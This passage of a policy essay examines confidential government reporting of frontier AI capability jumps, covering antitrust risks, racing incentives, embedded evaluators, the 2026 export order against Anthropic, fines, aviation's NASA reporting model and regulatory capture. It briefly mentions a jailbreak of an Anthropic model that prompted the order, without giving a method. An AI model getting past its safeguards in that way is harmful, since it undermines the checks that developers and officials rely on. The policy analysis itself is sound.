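The protection could disappear if the government acted as a go-between. Suppose an agency told OpenAI what Anthropic had reported, and both companies then delayed their next models. A plaintiff could argue that the agency had carried messages between them. Official approval might not be a defence. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld convictions of oil companies for fixing petrol prices, despite their argument that federal officials had known of the scheme and gone along with it. The developer-to-developer sharing that Kolt and colleagues propose would therefore need careful limits or a specific exemption.

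Amodei wants the government to mediate safety talks between companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver" for some of them. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start providing assurance on safety. Both could be right, since a company can test, report and publish on its own but takes a much larger legal risk if it agrees with competitors on how fast to train. Officials who need to warn several developers about the same danger could describe the threat and the fix without naming the company that found it or revealing its plans. Some recipients would still guess which company it was, because there are so few frontier developers.

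### Whether notice could support a slowdown

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement that the lawsuit cites, lists 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, reported a slightly higher count on 29 July. The signatories warn that automated research could produce results faster than people can understand or control them, and that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing all frontier AI development, but they do not ask for an immediate pause.

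Whether confidential reports could slow a race depends on why companies are racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose each company values mutual restraint at 4, mutual racing at 2, racing while the other holds back at 5, and holding back alone at 0. A company that learns its rival is holding back gets 5 by racing and 4 by also holding back, so the report gives it no reason to hold back.

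If the value of racing alone falls to 3, because a reckless win risks disaster for the winner too, a company's best choice depends on how likely its rival is to hold back. If *p* is that probability, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is more than two-thirds. Reliable information that raised the company's estimate of *p* from 50 to 80 per cent would change its decision from racing to holding back.

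*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If these papers are right about the payoffs, trustworthy reports could help a great deal. Restraining a company that expects to gain enormously by winning will take penalties as well as information.

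Capability reports alone are poor evidence that a company is holding back. A company that files none may have found nothing new, may have stopped looking, or may be hiding something. To solve this, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators, outside staff who have much the same access as employees and can check training as well as finished models. It compares them with the supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators and has since begun working with them. In the proposal's next step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, partly with government support. The last step would be to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, whose compliance would be harder to verify.

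In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turns the plan into five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and take in embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development, and slow progress at the frontier as a whole. Amodei welcomes the new incident channel with China but rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His company would gain if its closest competitors had to slow down too, but accepting evaluators without waiting for those competitors is a real burden.

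Speed of detection matters for any such agreement. Suppose a company that secretly breaks the limit gains one unit of advantage each month, then loses two units once the others find out and abandon the agreement. If they learn of it only from a quarterly summary, the company could gain three units, more than it loses. If an embedded evaluator notices within a week, the company gains only about a quarter of a unit, less than it loses. A company that intends to cheat may also file a false summary, so the evaluator's independent access matters as much as speed.

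Capability reports would be more useful for setting the limits. If several developers privately reported early jumps in AI research automation, officials could see that the whole industry was speeding up before this showed in public models. They could then tighten a limit that applies to all developers without revealing which company had advanced first. If officials restricted only the company that reported, its competitors would use the time to catch up and would have a good reason to report late.

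## What governments may do with a report and whether companies will file

A government gains little from a report it cannot act on. But if officials can use the report to fine the developer or block its model, the developer has a reason to file late, write vaguely or skip tests that might reveal something it would have to report. A promise not to punish companies that report solves only part of this problem, because a developer that has to hold back a model for a month loses the same sales whether officials meant to punish it or to protect the public.

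### Five possible responses

The table lists what officials could do about a capability jump, from the mildest response to the strongest.

| Response | What officials would do | Legal authority in the US now |
|---|---|---|
| Retest the finding | Repeat the developer's test or run a harder one | Only with the developer's consent |
| Warn defenders | Tell software makers, banks or hospitals what to fix | Yes, within the limits of trade-secret law |
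| Ask for a delay | Request that the developer hold the model back | Officials can ask, and the developer can refuse |
| Restrict release | Bar some or all customers from using the model | Export controls cover foreign nationals; no general power covers Americans |
| Take control | Direct the developer's work or seize the model | Doubtful without a new law |

Retesting and warning place little burden on the developer, so few companies would fear a channel limited to them. But if a developer planned to release a dangerous model the following week, such a channel would only allow officials to try to persuade it not to.

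Taking control has the weakest legal basis. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act, which Congress must periodically renew, lets a president require companies to fill government orders first. No court has decided whether this power extends to making a developer hand over or alter a model.

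That leaves a large gap between a polite request and an export ban. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government needs options in between, which it lacked in June 2026.

### What the government did in 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known US use of export controls of this kind. US citizens could in theory have kept using the models, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

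Anthropic and Emil Michael give different accounts of what led to the order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. Michael says the company refused to pull back a model after the government found out about the jailbreak, and was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Anthropic's statement does not mention a refusal. Neither account is conclusive, because the company had a commercial interest in calling the jailbreak narrow and Michael was defending the decision four months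 later.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Access began to return the next day (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthropic had spent the weeks before Fable 5's launch testing its safeguards with the US government and others, but this cooperation did not protect it from the order. The episode is still poor evidence that the government punishes candour. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of the jailbreak from a demonstration somebody shared with them, so a company that had told officials nothing could have received the same order.

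Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which both sides considered "on par" with Mythos, according to CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave access to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI had shown officials the model's capabilities before the launch, so in this case private notice led fairly directly to a delay. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. DW reported the wider launch in the week after the government eased its restrictions on Anthropic, which puts the delay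 at about two weeks.

No law required OpenAI to agree. An executive order that month had asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review 30 days before release, but officials had not yet set up the process. CNN found that companies were unsure who was in charge, because the request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department.

In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers until it had taken steps to secure US systems (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). Days later, on 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). President Trump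 has called it "morally binding" (Stan).

Michael is designing the Super Intelligence Force's incident-reporting system. In an interview on 16 October, the day after the force's first full meeting, he said that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line and that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. In November the Justice Department set up its own AI task force, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement and is the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). A developer's lawyer would reasonably assume that anything the company reports could reach a prosecutor.

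### What silence would cost

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing of 2 November, or about $185 million a day. The maximum fine in Moran's bill, $2 million a day, is about 1 per cent of that daily revenue.

A company that cared only about money would compare two expected costs:

- Silence costs *q* × *F* × *T*, where *q* is the chance that officials find out, *F* is the daily fine and *T* is the number of days of silence.
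- Reporting costs *r* × *L* × *D*, where *r* is how much the report raises the chance of a delayed release, *L* is the daily loss from the delay and *D* is its length in days.

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that would bring in a quarter of its revenue, or $46 million a day. An 18-day delay, the length of the June shutdown, would cost it about $830 million. If reporting raises the chance of such a delay by 20 percentage points, the expected cost of reporting is $166 million. Staying silent for 90 days with a 50 per cent chance of discovery has an expected cost of $90 million in fines, so silence is cheaper. The daily fine would have to be about $3.7 million for the two costs to be equal.

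| Chance of discovery | Expected fine for 90 days' silence | Reporting is cheaper if it raises the chance of delay by less than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $18 million | 2 points |
| 50% | $90 million | 11 points |
| 90% | $162 million | 19 points |

This result depends heavily on the assumed loss from a delay. The lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue, and some customers would buy later. If the true loss were a quarter of the revenue, reporting would have an expected cost of about $42 million, and staying silent would cost more. A rival's launch during the delay would raise the cost of reporting again. Companies also have reasons to report that the formula leaves out, such as their reputation and their staff's consciences.

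A fixed fine is also much harder on smaller companies. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million earns less than $1.4 million a day, so the same daily fine would exceed its revenue. The EU's AI Act instead sets the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year, 3 per cent is about $2 billion, which Moran's fine would take nearly three years to reach.

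Neither type of fine addresses a developer that avoids testing for sudden capability advances. A company that never runs the test may never trigger the reporting deadline in Moran's bill, and raising the fine makes skipping the test more attractive. Only a separate duty to test, with its own penalty, would remove the advantage of not testing.

Michael's threat makes it riskier for a developer to stay silent, because export controls could cost it far more than $2 million a day. But he has not defined what counts as failing to cooperate, so a developer that reported a frightening model and then objected to a delay might fear the same treatment as one that had hidden the model.

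### Why airline pilots report to NASA

American aviation has faced the same conflict since the 1970s. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

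The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had aviation expertise but no power over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA has run the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a description of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may telephone for details, then remove everything that identifies the person and return the part of the form that carried the name. The FAA sees the lesson but not who supplied it. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend the licence, provided that:

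- the person filed within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.

NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached, so the system does not shelter the worst cases.

The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which suggests that people trust it. The count is weaker evidence about safety. Filing is voluntary, and people have the most reason to file when they fear that someone saw the mistake, so NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how often a problem occurs.

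Good reports also do not guarantee action. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Years earlier, pilots had used the system to complain about helicopters near the airport. The National Transportation Safety Board later found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a commercial aircraft and a helicopter there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. The FAA had data showing the danger but did not move the helicopter route until after the crash.

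Much of the design of NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots would not work for AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but there are so few frontier developers that a description of a model would often identify its maker. Pilots also usually report past mistakes, and the FAA can fix a confusing chart without grounding the pilot who misread it. When a developer reports a capability jump, the hazard is its own product, and acting on the report may mean holding that product back.

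AI reporting could copy aviation's separation between the office that receives reports and the office that imposes penalties. CAISI has technical staff and no power to penalise anyone, but it is a less natural equivalent of NASA than it once looked because it sits in the same department as the bureau that runs export controls. Individual engineers could still benefit from an aviation-style channel. A large developer employs enough of them that a neutral office could conceal which one had filed a report, even if it could not conceal the company.

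### Safe harbours for AI

In September 2026 GovAI recommended that governments try out safe harbour arrangements to encourage early, candid reports. It also proposed wider duties for developers. They would have to preserve specified data and report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases. Developers would then have to plan repairs, and officials would check that they made them.

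NASA takes aviation reports largely on trust, whereas GovAI would have outsiders investigate the serious ones. GovAI's approach suits a small industry in which one event may matter enormously. But its recommendations cover only incidents and near misses. A developer that discovered a new capability in a model that was working normally would get no protection unless lawmakers extended the safe harbour to capability findings.

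A trial is a sensible first step because nobody knows how much protection is needed. Protection only from fines for late reporting would not cover a delayed release, which companies fear more, while protection from everything could let a company report its own recklessness and escape the consequences. The use restrictions in Moran's bill are a compromise that keeps a report out of lawsuits and enforcement but lets officials counter a danger to the public.

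That exception is necessary, but it is also what companies would fear most. A government could reduce that fear by giving written reasons for any restriction it places on a model after a report, setting an end date, and applying the same restriction to any competitor's model with the same ability. Equal treatment matters most to a company's incentive to report, because rivals could otherwise use the delay to catch up. In its statement, Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

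### Checking that reports are true

Under US law, knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency can bring up to five years in prison, even if the report was voluntary. Staying silent about a capability jump is usually legal. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise a company to say as little as possible, and any safe harbour has to offer enough protection to outweigh that advice.

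Officials also need a way to catch lies and omissions. In the example above, raising the chance of discovery from 10 to 50 per cent increases the expected fine as much as multiplying the fine by five.

Record-keeping is the least burdensome check. A law could require developers to keep the date, settings and full results of every dangerous-capability test, including tests stopped early. An inspector could then compare a company's report with its records. GovAI's recommendation on preserving data would serve this purpose for incidents. Records show what a company did with its results, but they are little help if the company chose easy tests.

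Outside testers can find that problem by running tests the developer did not choose. They need the same version of the model that staff use, without the safeguards that would make it refuse requests, and enough time to get good results. Embedded evaluators or resident officials would see more, including discussions about whether to run a test at all, but they cost the most and are the most likely to grow sympathetic to the people they work beside.

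Employees often know about an advance first. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former staff and contractors who report concerns to their managers, federal regulators or Congress. It would cover security lapses that could let a foreign entity obtain the technology, violations of federal law, and failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Someone who lost a job for reporting could complain to the Labor Department, and go to court if the department had not ruled within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not make staff sign these rights away.

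Grassley's bill covers dangers even when the company has broken no law, which matters for capability jumps. A 2016 federal law already lets people disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who told CAISI about a startling but legal test result could not count on that protection. Even under Grassley's bill, the engineer would have to argue that the company had failed to respond to the danger, which might be hard in the first week.

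California's SB 53 has protected some employees who report dangers since January 2026. It covers those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A researcher outside the safety teams who came across a dangerous capability might not qualify. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

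### Who would read the reports

CAISI is the federal body best suited to judging a capability report, but it is underfunded. IFP puts its funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year, $10 million loan. Anthropic took in that much every two hours in the third quarter. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for basic evaluations and standards, and $84 million to be properly equipped. Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate is close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. FedScoop also reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year.

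Reading reports would use only a small part of such a budget. If developers filed 36 a year and three specialists spent two weeks on each, the work would occupy about five full-time staff. Retesting the findings would cost far more, because it requires computing power and people who can get an unfamiliar model to perform at its best at short notice.

A lack of money may be easier to fix than CAISI's leadership turnover and its halt in publishing research. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that somebody had directed CAISI to stop publishing its test findings. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026). In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News (2026) described a "tiny" division that still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. CAISI does not need to publish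 to receive confidential reports, but developers would have less recent work to go by when deciding whether to trust its judgement.

The centre, now called CAISSI, has also become somewhat less independent of politics. The administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. This may speed up decisions, since Cairncross can reach the president's staff faster than a Commerce Department division can. It also means that a developer who confides in the testers may be informing the people who would decide whether to restrict its model.

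Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must start rebuilding its expertise now. A reporting duty alone would not do this. If Congress created the duty before the office was ready, early reports might go unread, and developers would learn that filing brought them risk but no help.

### Capture and misuse

Critics of secret reporting fear that officials will grow too close to the companies or use what they learn against them.

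Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Secrecy makes it easier, because outsiders cannot see what the agency knew or challenge what the companies told it. In a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Columbia University finance professor David Beim found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they examined. One interviewee said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. An AI office would be at least as vulnerable, since it would depend on developers for its evidence and probably for many of its recruits.

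A developer could also use alarming reports to shape the rules. Michael has complained about companies that ask the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that rivals do not get there first. A leading developer might privately report that its current model is barely safe and recommend a ban on anything stronger, which would preserve its lead. The developer may be honestly worried, but officials who see only its evidence have no good way to tell.

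Defenders of confidential reporting can answer that regulatory capture is already possible without it. When a developer reports nothing, it alone holds the evidence, and officials rely on whatever its lobbyists choose to mention. An agency that receives test results from every developer can compare them and notice when one is exaggerating. This reply is fair if the agency tests some claims itself and publishes the reasoning behind its rules, so that the public can debate them without seeing each report that prompted them.

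Misuse by officials is a harder objection to answer, because the events of 2026 make it easy to imagine. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when the Commerce Department issued its order, and Michael later said that the company's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion. No public evidence shows that the dispute caused the order. But a company in Anthropic's position would have to wonder whether it did, and the letter gave no detailed reasons that the company could check. Officials also approved GPT-5.6's customers one by one, which gave them a chance to favour friendly companies, whether or not they took it. A confidential report would let officials who wanted to misuse their power learn earlier which model to target.

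The best reply is that the government did all this without any reporting law. A statute could add limits that did not exist in June, such as a ban on using reports for unrelated purposes and a right to a quick, closed hearing before a judge. Officials could still ignore those limits, so someone outside the agency would also have to check whether they obeyed them. Inspectors general do this inside departments, but President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office answers to Congress. If its auditors could read every report and every decision that followed, they could tell legislators in confidence whether officials had treated similar companies alike.
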